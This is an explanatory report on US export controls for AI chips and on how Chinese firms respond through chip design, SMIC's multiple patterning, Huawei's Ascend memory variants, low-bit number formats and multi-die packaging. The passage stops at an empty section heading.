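# Chip design, advanced packaging and older-node chips as Chinese responses to US export controls, and US limits on packaged systems

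## What do US chip controls restrict, and where does packaging come in?

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a government licence before sending China the most powerful artificial-intelligence chips or the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, which also apply outside the United States. For example, they usually cover a powerful chip that a Taiwanese company makes for a Chinese customer, because the factory uses American tools.

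Chinese companies can therefore no longer buy the best chips freely, and their own factories use a less advanced manufacturing process. In response, designers rework chips to limit the performance lost to this process. Other firms join several pieces of silicon into one part, side by side or in a stack, and some of that silicon can come from older production lines. Much of this happens in packaging, the stage after the silicon leaves the factory, which the industry long regarded as cheap finishing work.

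### From a design file to a server

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used in AI models. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a useful example because it was among the chips that the first US controls kept out of China.

Nvidia owns no chip factory. Its engineers design the circuit with electronic design automation software, mostly from American suppliers, and produce a file that describes every layer of the chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to the October 2023 rules that a firm headquartered in China needs a US licence to send out the design file of a controlled chip if it used American design software. A manufacturer that accepts an unlicensed file and makes the chip may become part of the violation. But foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs, have no technology for determining a chip's performance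 from its design file, so they rely mainly on what the customer tells them.

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the H100, then fabricates the circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. It repeatedly coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it through a mask, and etches away or deposits material where the pattern allows. Each exposure covers only a small area, so the machine moves across the wafer and prints the H100's circuit about sixty times. Each copy is later cut from the wafer as a separate piece of silicon, called a die. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area the machine can print in one exposure.

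A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Nodes are named by a length in nanometres (28, 14, 7, 5) that no longer matches any physical dimension, but a smaller number mostly means that more transistors fit on each square millimetre. The H100 is made on TSMC's 5-nanometre family. At about 28 nm and above, transistors are planar, meaning the channel that carries the current lies flat with the switching gate on top. From about 16/14 nm down, manufacturers raise the channel into a fin so that the gate wraps around three sides and less current leaks. These transistors and the designs that followed them are non-planar. US rules set the boundary of "advanced" at the change from planar to non-planar transistors, so a 14 nm chip legally counts as advanced even though the technology is more than ten years old.

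US controls require foreign foundries to get a licence before supplying controlled chips to Chinese customers, and make it hard for Chinese foundries to buy the equipment for advanced nodes.

After fabrication, a saw or laser cuts the wafer into individual dies. The foundry may do this itself or send the wafer to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, which packages and tests chips for other firms. Loose dies are small and easy to ship but awkward to classify. CSET points out that a loose die's performance figure can differ from that of the finished chip. In a package with several dies, each die has a lower figure than the whole package, but a die packaged alone may have a higher figure than the finished chip because manufacturers often switch off part of the circuit later.

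A package is the finished part that holds one or more dies, often with memory, and connects them to a circuit board. An AI processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers, so the H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. A circuit board has far too few wires for that connection, so TSMC mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer of dense wiring usually made of silicon. Methods that join dies side by side or in stacks, with far denser connections than a board allows, are called advanced packaging.

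Nvidia now depends on advanced packaging for the processor as well as the memory. Its dies had grown close to the maximum size that can be printed, and with the Blackwell generation in 2024 it moved from one die per processor to two (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). A high-speed link lets the two dies work as one processor.

The same technique opens a gap in the controls. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes how a customer could order a die with slightly fewer transistors than the number at which a foundry must carry out additional checks, then hire an outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) company to build that die into a package that exceeds the performance limit. The foundry would never see the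 package. BIS added that a contract may bar a foundry from analysing the design file even when the foundry does the packaging itself.

After packaging, the tester runs each package, rejects the failures and shuts off faulty blocks in the rest. For instance, a full H100 die has 144 processor blocks, and Nvidia sells its main server version with 132 of them working. Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on boards, typically eight to a server. A separate entry on the US control list covers boards and computers that contain controlled chips, so the controls still apply if a buyer in China orders a whole server.

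### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

BIS keeps a control list of goods, software and technology, and entry 3A090 covers AI chips above certain performance levels. Exporters need a licence to ship listed items to certain destinations, but listing is not a ban. For China, BIS has usually reviewed applications for these chips under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them by default.

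Suppliers need a licence to send goods that fall under US export rules to companies on the Entity List, and for some of these companies the requirement also covers goods made abroad with American technology. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 13 Chinese firms that develop AI chips to the list. It added another 16 firms in January 2025, 14 in China and two in Singapore. A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule automatically extending the list to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but suspended it less than two months later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

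The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to items that foreign companies make outside the United States. An item falls under US export law if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. For example, an accelerator that TSMC makes for a Chinese start-up is covered because TSMC's production lines include machines from American makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. This is true even though neither firm is American and the chip never passes through the United States. If the chip exceeds the performance levels, TSMC needs a licence from BIS to send it to China.

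The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this approach by arguing that nobody can make advanced chips without US technology, software and tools. That was roughly true of the foundries outside China, which is why a rule about American machines could govern a trade between Taiwan and Shenzhen. The rule now places any foreign-made chip above the limits under US export law wherever it is going, although whether the chip needs a licence still depends on the destination and the buyer.

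### One number for computing power

Control by performance requires a measure, and BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). The formula rests on the multiply-accumulate, the basic step of matrix arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of 2 is there because one multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Data sheets usually list operations already, so readers can skip the factor and multiply trillions of operations per second by bit length. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

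Multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from changing the score by quoting a different number format. The H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same in both. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest one counts. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that TPP also ignores sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros that lets vendors advertise doubled speeds.

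The main TPP threshold has been 4,800 since 2022. The H100 scores more than three times that. Nvidia's older A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 4,992, just above the threshold. TPP measures theoretical peak performance. It does not account for memory size, memory speed or the links between chips, all of which affect how much of that peak a user gets.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

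- **October 2022.** BIS required licences for exports to China of chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data connection of at least 600 gigabytes per second, and restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with slower connections.
- **October 2023.** BIS dropped the connection test, which caught the A800 and H800, and added performance density (TPP divided by die area) to catch smaller chips. It also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world.
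- **December 2024.** BIS added controls on HBM and on more manufacturing equipment, with new foreign direct product rules for the equipment.
- **January 2025.** BIS made foundries and OSAT companies presume that an advanced die needs a licence unless the designer has approval or a trusted party confirms a low enough transistor count. The same month it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that it never enforced.
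- **January 2026.** BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for some sales to China, up to the level of Nvidia's H200.
- **May 2026.** BIS issued guidance that Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China still need a licence.
- **November 2026.** BIS restricted remote access to AI chips in foreign data centres, narrowed the options of foundries and packagers under the January 2025 rule, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

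### What applies in December 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 uses the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so both have a TPP of about 15,800.

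Under the easier policy, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must certify that they will not delay any American order, and an independent US laboratory must test samples in the United States before export. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip packaged in Taiwan must be shipped there first to qualify. Direct shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial.

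Little of this trade seems to be left. Deliveries also needed Chinese import licences, granted case by case, and the first H200s reached China only in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed data-centre products of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licensing policy remains in place.

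In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the receiving office is in another country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig traces this requirement to November 2023. Its status had been in doubt since May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which overlapped with older requirements. The guidance allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to continue using and servicing chips already in place until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide", as another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), observed.

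A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on a thousand of them, without any chip changing hands. CSET had identified this gap in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, now requires a licence to supply AI chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that sells a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold for a significant volume is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation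 systems like those of online shops and social networks are exempt.

The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts American companies there. The rule affects packaging too. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or OSAT company had several ways to show that a die did not belong in a controlled AI chip. The November rule closes some of them when the designer or its parent company is located in certain countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule left the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule intact. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so details may change, but companies already have to comply.

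### Selling to China and building in China

Nearly all the controls above limit what companies may sell to China or let Chinese customers use. These limits work because they depend on cooperation from companies outside China, such as Nvidia, TSMC, an OSAT company in Malaysia or a data-centre owner in Singapore, that stand to lose a great deal if BIS cuts them off.

On paper, US law may reach even a chip that Chinese companies design, make, package and buy. The foreign direct product rule can cover a chip that a Chinese plant makes with American machines, and the licence requirements apply to transfers within a country as well as to exports. But the companies have little reason to apply for a licence that BIS would probably refuse, so a TPP threshold does not stop a Chinese factory from making chips that exceed it. The United States can still limit the supply of what Chinese companies need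 to make these chips, chiefly manufacturing equipment, HBM, design software and dies from foreign foundries.

Quoting a single "gap" makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States in 2025, the B300, with the best that Nvidia could export under the controls. The ratio in TPP was 23.6 before the H200 decision and 3.54 after it. Both figures assume that nobody outside the reach of US controls makes a comparable chip, but they also rate the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese accelerator that joins two processor dies in one package and scores far above 4,800. Huawei could offer the 910C in China even though the controls would have required Nvidia to get a licence to sell a similar chip there. Huawei's difficulty is volume, and they put its production capacity at 5.3% of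 Nvidia's in 2025.

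## How can chip design make up for a weaker manufacturing process?

Huawei increasingly depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make its chips, and SMIC must work without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV machines print circuits using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, has never received permission to sell one to China. SMIC instead uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nm light. In a single exposure, the best of these print lines at a pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines) of about 80 nm.

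SMIC has still shipped three generations of 7 nm-class chips, which it calls N+1, N+2 and N+3. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses the newest process, N+3, whose most closely spaced wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a report from the teardown laboratory of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. According to the report, SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

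Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade, because Chinese-made advanced lithography machines will probably not arrive until after 2030. Shilov (2026), in *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*, reported that a laboratory had made working transistors of the type that leading foundries use at their newest nodes, but put a Chinese 3 nm production process years away.

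### Multiple patterning

A foundry can print lines closer together than one exposure allows by building the pattern in several passes. The simplest way is to print every second line with one mask and the lines in between with another. If the second exposure is slightly misaligned, half the lines end up too close to their neighbours.

For the tightest layers, foundries use a self-aligned method that needs only one exposure to set the position of all the lines. The numbers below are those that STEEL Team and colleagues reconstructed for the fins of N+3's transistors:

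1. Print a row of temporary ridges at a pitch of 128 nm.
2. Coat the ridges with a thin film, then etch the film off the flat surfaces so that it stays only on the two sides of each ridge.
3. Remove the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge stood, at a pitch of 64 nm.
4. Treat the walls as new ridges and repeat the coating, etching and removal. The pitch falls to 32 nm.
5. Etch the pattern into the layer below, and use further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

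Stopping after the third step and then etching and cutting gives double patterning. The full sequence is quadruple patterning.

Many of the extra exposures are for cuts, and each has to line up with the pattern underneath. Every pass also takes time on machines for coating, exposure, etching and inspection, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers. A stray particle or a misplaced cut can ruin a die on any pass. If each extra pass spoiled 0.5% of the dies, twenty passes would spoil almost 10%. Small errors in film thickness also become errors in line width. On N+3's tightest metal layer, the team found wires alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, a pattern consistent with quadruple patterning.

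### What the teardown measured

The team cut through a Kirin 9030 Pro and imaged the cross-sections with an electron microscope. For comparison, it did the same to MediaTek's Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6 is also an improved 7 nm process, but TSMC had EUV machines available for it. Comparing the two chips is therefore a fair but rough test of how much the export controls have held SMIC back.

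Chip designers assemble most of a circuit from standard cells, which are small, ready-made logic circuits of fixed height that software arranges in rows. Cell height and the pitch of the transistor gates largely determine how many transistors fit in a given area.

| | SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030 Pro) | TSMC N6 (Helio G99) |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest metal pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of that layer | quadruple | double |
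| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

The density figures are estimated from the dimensions of two common circuits, a logic gate and a storage element, rather than from a count of the chip's transistors. Since the gate pitch is the same, N+3's lead of about 5% comes entirely from its shorter cells. By the same method, N+3 is about 22% denser than N+2. The microscope images cover only a handful of places on each chip, so differences of a nanometre or two mean little.

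SMIC's process is still 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's much newer 18A process. Its metal pitch made the headline because it is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors, which are made on 18A. This metal layer only carries short connections inside a cell, and Intel can leave its pitch looser because 18A moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

### Layout changes that recover density

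SMIC made up much of the difference by changing the layout of the cells. The industry calls this design-technology co-optimisation, because the foundry and the chip designer have to adjust the process and the circuits together.

One change is to use fewer fins per transistor, which makes the cell shorter but reduces the current the transistor can drive. The first fin-based processes gave each transistor three or four fins. N+3 uses two, as do N6's densest cells. SMIC recovers some of the lost current by making the fins taller and narrower, about 9.5 times as high as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. Fins of this shape are harder to make close together. TSMC also offers three-fin cells for the parts of a circuit that limit its speed, but the team found only two-fin cells in the Kirin. If SMIC offers only two-fin cells, Huawei's designers cannot use larger, faster cells in those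 parts.

N+3 also makes cells shorter by moving the metal contact that connects each gate to the wiring. Designers used to place this contact beside the active region, where current flows, so that a slight misplacement could not short-circuit the transistor, but the extra strip made every cell taller. N+3 removes the strip by putting the contact directly over the active region, which N6 does not do. Both processes also narrow the isolating gap between neighbouring cells in a row from two gate widths to one. The narrower gap alters the behaviour of nearby transistors, so the design software has to model the effect.

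One of the Kirin's processor cores has almost the same architecture as in the previous chip, which was made on N+2, but is about 22% smaller. Huawei used the saved space to add another of these cores, increase the graphics units from four to six and enlarge the caches, while keeping the die nearly the same size.

### Density without efficiency

Power consumption is much harder to fix. STEEL Team and colleagues compared Huawei's fastest core, which draws 4.5 W, with Apple's low-power core. Apple's core draws 1 W and is 20% faster on integer work, so it does about 5.4 times as much of that work per unit of energy.

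Apple's lead over Huawei comes from better cores as well as newer TSMC nodes. Even the fast core in Apple's M1, from 2020, is 57% faster on integer work than Huawei's at a similar power of 4.5 W, partly because it does 35% more in each clock cycle. Huawei's fastest core does about as much per cycle as a 2021 design from Arm, the British company whose cores most phones use. But the effects of core design and manufacturing process are hard to separate. A wide core needs many transistors, and a denser process makes room for them. A better process also lets a chip reach the same speed at a lower voltage, which saves power because power rises roughly with the square of the voltage.

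Huawei's progress from one chip to the next was uneven for the same reasons. The Kirin's smallest cores became 45% more efficient on integer work. The middle cores did 17% more integer work per clock cycle, but their power use rose faster than their speed, so their efficiency fell by 7%.

### One processor die, two kinds of memory

SMIC now also uses N+3 to make an AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 950PR, according to Chinese reports relayed by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. For AI chips, Huawei can also design around the parts it can get.

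High-bandwidth memory is scarce in China, so Huawei packages the same Ascend 950 processor die with two different types of memory. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei leader Xu (2025) presented the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. Both perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second on the 950PR and 4 terabytes per second on the 950DT.

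A language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In both stages, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory.

For each token, the chip performs one multiply-accumulate per weight, which counts as two operations. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, so the chip performs two operations per byte it reads when processing one token. With a 2,000-token prompt, it performs 4,000 operations per byte, because it can use each weight for all the tokens before fetching the next weight.

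To keep its arithmetic units busy, the 950PR needs 1,000 ÷ 1.6 = 625 operations per byte. The 950DT needs 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250. Dividing the operations available by the operations needed gives the highest share of its arithmetic that each chip can use:

| Task | Operations per byte | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Decode, one user | 2 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
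| Decode, 64 users at once | 128 | 20% | 51% |

Faster memory would not speed up prefill. In decode, the 950DT is 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR because it has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth. For example, a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights occupies 100 gigabytes. The 950PR takes 62.5 milliseconds to read all the weights, which it must do for each token, so it can generate at most 16 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 40 on the 950DT.

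Serving many users together helps because they share each reading of the weights, but the calculation makes decode look better than it is for two reasons. The chip must also read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, and users can't share these reads because each has a separate cache. Many large models also send each token through only a few of their "expert" sub-networks, so each expert's weights are used for fewer of the tokens in a batch.

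The type of memory in the 950PR is unclear. Xu called it Huawei's own "low-cost HBM". Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the ordinary memory in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. Either way, the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, which Tom's Hardware lists at 3.2 terabytes per second.

The first product fell short of the announced figures. Tom's Hardware reported that the Atlas 350, a card built around the 950PR and launched in March 2026, has 112 gigabytes of memory instead of 128 and performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second instead of 2,000. Shan and Patel (2026) give a likely reason in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. Only a fraction of the processor dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei grades both and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors,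 whereas Nvidia grades only the processors. This lets Huawei sell parts it would otherwise throw away, but buyers get less memory and speed than Huawei announced.

The 950DT has taken longer. The first computing cluster built on it began operating in mid-November, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

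### Smaller numbers

Both versions of the 950 can also work with shorter numbers than the 910C can. AI developers have usually stored weights in 16 bits. Using 8 bits halves the memory a model occupies and the data the chip must move, and multipliers for shorter numbers need much less silicon. Using 4 bits halves the memory and data again, and the 950 performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, twice its 8-bit rate. In the decode example above, 4-bit weights would raise the single-user limit on the 950PR from 16 tokens per second to 32 with the same memory.

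Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so designers let a group of numbers share a scale, a common factor that multiplies all of them. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several such formats. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits each. Before scaling, the largest value is 6 and the smallest above zero is 0.5. If one number in the group is 6 and the others are around 0.2, the others all round to zero.

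Nvidia's NVFP4 reduces this problem by using groups of 16 numbers and a more precise scale. Huawei's HiF4 uses groups of 64 but adds small corrections for each set of eight and each set of four within them. Both average about 4.5 bits per number.

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, measured how much accuracy two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Huawei's openPangu-7B, lost when converted to low-bit formats. They converted both the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it runs). The table gives the fall in average score on four benchmarks, relative to the 16-bit original, when they simply rounded the numbers.

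| Format | Qwen3-8B | openPangu-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, MXFP8 | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 8-bit, HiF8 (Huawei) | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 4-bit, plain integers | 72.3% | 67.4% |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 4-bit, NVFP4 (Nvidia) | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit, HiF4 (Huawei) | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Models lose little accuracy at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the loss depends heavily on the format. The only 4-bit format that Huawei announced for the Ascend 950 is MXFP4, the weakest of the three in which numbers share a scale. Adjusting the models before conversion reduced MXFP4's loss to between 6% and 7%. The researchers all work for Huawei, which has an interest in its own formats, but Nvidia's format still came out narrowly ahead in their tests on Qwen3-8B. Huawei's HiF4 format arrives with the Ascend 960. Huawei now plans to release a version of that chip in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители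 Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

One compromise is to store the weights in 4 bits but compute in a longer format, which saves memory and bandwidth but leaves the faster 4-bit arithmetic unused. Luo and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that developers used MXFP4 only in this way. That has since changed, at least on Nvidia's chips. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes a system that runs the expert layers of DeepSeek's V4 model with both weights and activations in MXFP4.

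DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V4 with its expert weights already in 4 bits and the rest mostly in 8. It also redesigned the model to shrink the KV cache about fiftyfold for very long texts. Huawei's chips could run V4 from the day of its release. Model developers can thus help relieve the memory shortage too, which makes it hard to judge a chip by the speed of a service running on it. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). Since the models differ, the comparison reflects M4 as much as the 950DT.

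### The gap that remains

The 950's total processing performance (TPP) is 8,000 at both 8 and 4 bits, so shorter number formats do not raise it. Its score is about half the H100's and below the 910C's 12,800, partly because Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working ones from each wafer. Short formats make the 950 more useful for running models, but rival chips support them too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 at 4 bits.

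Layout techniques have brought the transistor density of SMIC's N+3 process level with that of a TSMC process several generations old. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre, twice as many as N+3. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that a future N+4 could reach 137.8 million, on par with TSMC's 5 nm process, by removing one row of wiring from each cell and placing the gates closer together. SMIC would need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer. It would also likely narrow the space between the two types of transistor in each cell, which TSMC already did at 3 nm.

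Matching the memory to the task stops Huawei from wasting HBM on prefill, but every answer still has to go through decode, where memory bandwidth determines the speed.

Huawei plans to quadruple the computing power of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the move to the N+4 manufacturing process to increase density by only about 20%, so most of the increase in computing power would have to come from putting more silicon into each package.

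## How do several smaller dies in one package stand in for a better chip?

Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than about 850 square millimetres (mm²) in one exposure, and Nvidia's H100 is already close to that limit. To put more silicon than that into a processor, designers place two or more dies side by side in one package.

Splitting a processor into smaller dies can also save money. In *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*, Loh and Swaminathan, both engineers at AMD, estimate that the company's first EPYC server processor, which had four dies of eight cores each, cost about 40% less than a hypothetical single die of 32 cores. AMD was not working around export controls when it designed the processor.

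### From tested dies to a finished package

The most common version for AI chips uses a silicon interposer. The dimensions below come from *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of SJ Semiconductor, which dominates this kind of packaging in China.

1. **Test the dies.** The packager forms tiny metal bumps on the finished wafer to serve as contacts, and probes check each die's voltages, timing and functions. After cutting the wafer, the packager keeps only the dies that passed, which the industry calls known-good dies. SJ Semiconductor's finest bumps are 12 micrometres wide and 20 micrometres apart from centre to centre, and one die can have several hundred thousand of them.
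2. **Make the interposer.** A manufacturer prints layers of copper wiring on another silicon wafer and etches deep holes into it, which it fills with copper. These through-silicon vias carry power and signals down through the interposer. An ordinary interposer has no transistors, so few of them fail. If it has to be larger than one exposure, the manufacturer prints neighbouring areas separately and stitches their wiring together.
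3. **Attach the dies and memory.** A machine places the processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer and joins the bumps to its contacts. A resin fills the gaps and protects the joints.
4. **Thin the interposer.** The packager glues it to a temporary carrier, because it breaks easily when thin, and grinds the back until the copper in the vias shows. Some packagers do this before attaching the dies.
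5. **Mount it on a substrate.** The substrate is a small board of resin and copper that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server's circuit board. SJ Semiconductor can make finished packages more than 75 millimetres on each side.
6. **Test the whole package.** By this stage, a fault can cost the packager every part inside.

A cheaper alternative replaces the interposer with silicon bridges, small pieces of silicon that sit only under the edges where two dies meet. AMD's MI200 accelerator uses bridges to connect eight memory stacks to two processor dies, according to Loh and Swaminathan. A bridge needs much less silicon than an interposer, and the package can grow without one large piece of silicon underneath.

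### What it costs to cross between dies

Signals travel faster and use less energy within a die than between dies. The size of the difference depends on how the dies are connected. According to Loh and Swaminathan, links across an ordinary substrate typically carry a few tens of gigabytes per second, because the substrate has room for relatively few wires. An interposer can fit thousands of wires side by side and carry hundreds of gigabytes per second or more.

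The targets in UCIe, an open industry standard for links between dies, show roughly how much energy and time these links take. The first version, from 2022, set a target of 0.25 picojoules per bit over an interposer or bridge, and 0.5 over a substrate. Sending and receiving together should take no more than 2 nanoseconds, which is a few clock cycles.

Bandwidth is a bigger problem for Huawei than energy use. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's systems, reports that the two processor dies in the Ascend 910C exchange up to 540 gigabytes per second in total. At UCIe's target of 0.25 picojoules per bit, that traffic would use only about 1 watt, in a package that draws hundreds. Each die reads its own memory at 1,600 gigabytes per second, but even if it had the whole link to itself, it would read the other die's memory at only about a third of that speed. Nvidia advertises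 10,000 gigabytes per second for the link between the two dies of its Blackwell processors.

The 910C therefore works more like two processors sharing a package than one larger processor. If the 540 gigabytes per second cover both directions, each die can send its neighbour 270 gigabytes per second. According to figures that Epoch AI cites, each die can send 196 gigabytes per second to dies in other packages over Huawei's network, so sharing a package gives the two dies only a modest advantage.

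Software can reduce the traffic between dies when a task divides neatly. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek's R1 model on a system of 384 packages. They spread the model's "expert" sub-networks over 320 dies, with one expert on each. Each expert's weights are stored in the memory next to the die that uses them, so only the much smaller intermediate results travel between dies. Two-die packages are less well suited to tasks that require both dies to read the same large body of data.

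### Why smaller dies waste less silicon

A single defect in the wrong place can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have one. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die with an area of A square centimetres has this chance of having none:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The processor dies in the 910C measure about 665 mm² each, and those in the newer Ascend 950 about 400 mm². Assume 0.3 defects per square centimetre:

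- A 665 mm² die has an average of 6.65 × 0.3 ≈ 2.0 defects, so Y = exp(−2.0), or about 14%.
- A 400 mm² die has an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 defects, so Y = exp(−1.2), or about 30%.

The same wafer area therefore gives more than twice as much working silicon when the foundry prints the smaller die, and each good square millimetre costs 45% as much as on the larger one.

The defect rate is illustrative, because SMIC's true figure is not public. Epoch AI uses a similar rate in an example of its own: it assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The advantage of small dies depends heavily on this number:

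| Defects per cm² | Yield, 665 mm² die | Yield, 400 mm² die | Cost of good silicon, small dies relative to large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 14% | 27% |

Splitting a processor into smaller dies helps most when the manufacturing process causes many defects. A foundry with few defects can print large dies without wasting much silicon, which is one reason Nvidia still makes its dies nearly as large as lithography machines allow.

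The formula underestimates how many dies Huawei can sell. A manufacturer can still sell a die with its faulty blocks switched off, as Nvidia does with the H100. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than a random scatter would. Both effects help large dies more than small ones, so the real saving is probably smaller than the table shows.

Small dies only help if the packager tests them first. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only 9 out of 100 dies of 800 mm² work. The same silicon cut into 400 mm² dies gives 200, of which 60 work, enough for 30 packages with two dies each. But if the packager joined untested small dies at random, both would work in only 30% × 30% = 9% of the packages, the same share as with the large die.

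### Losses in assembly

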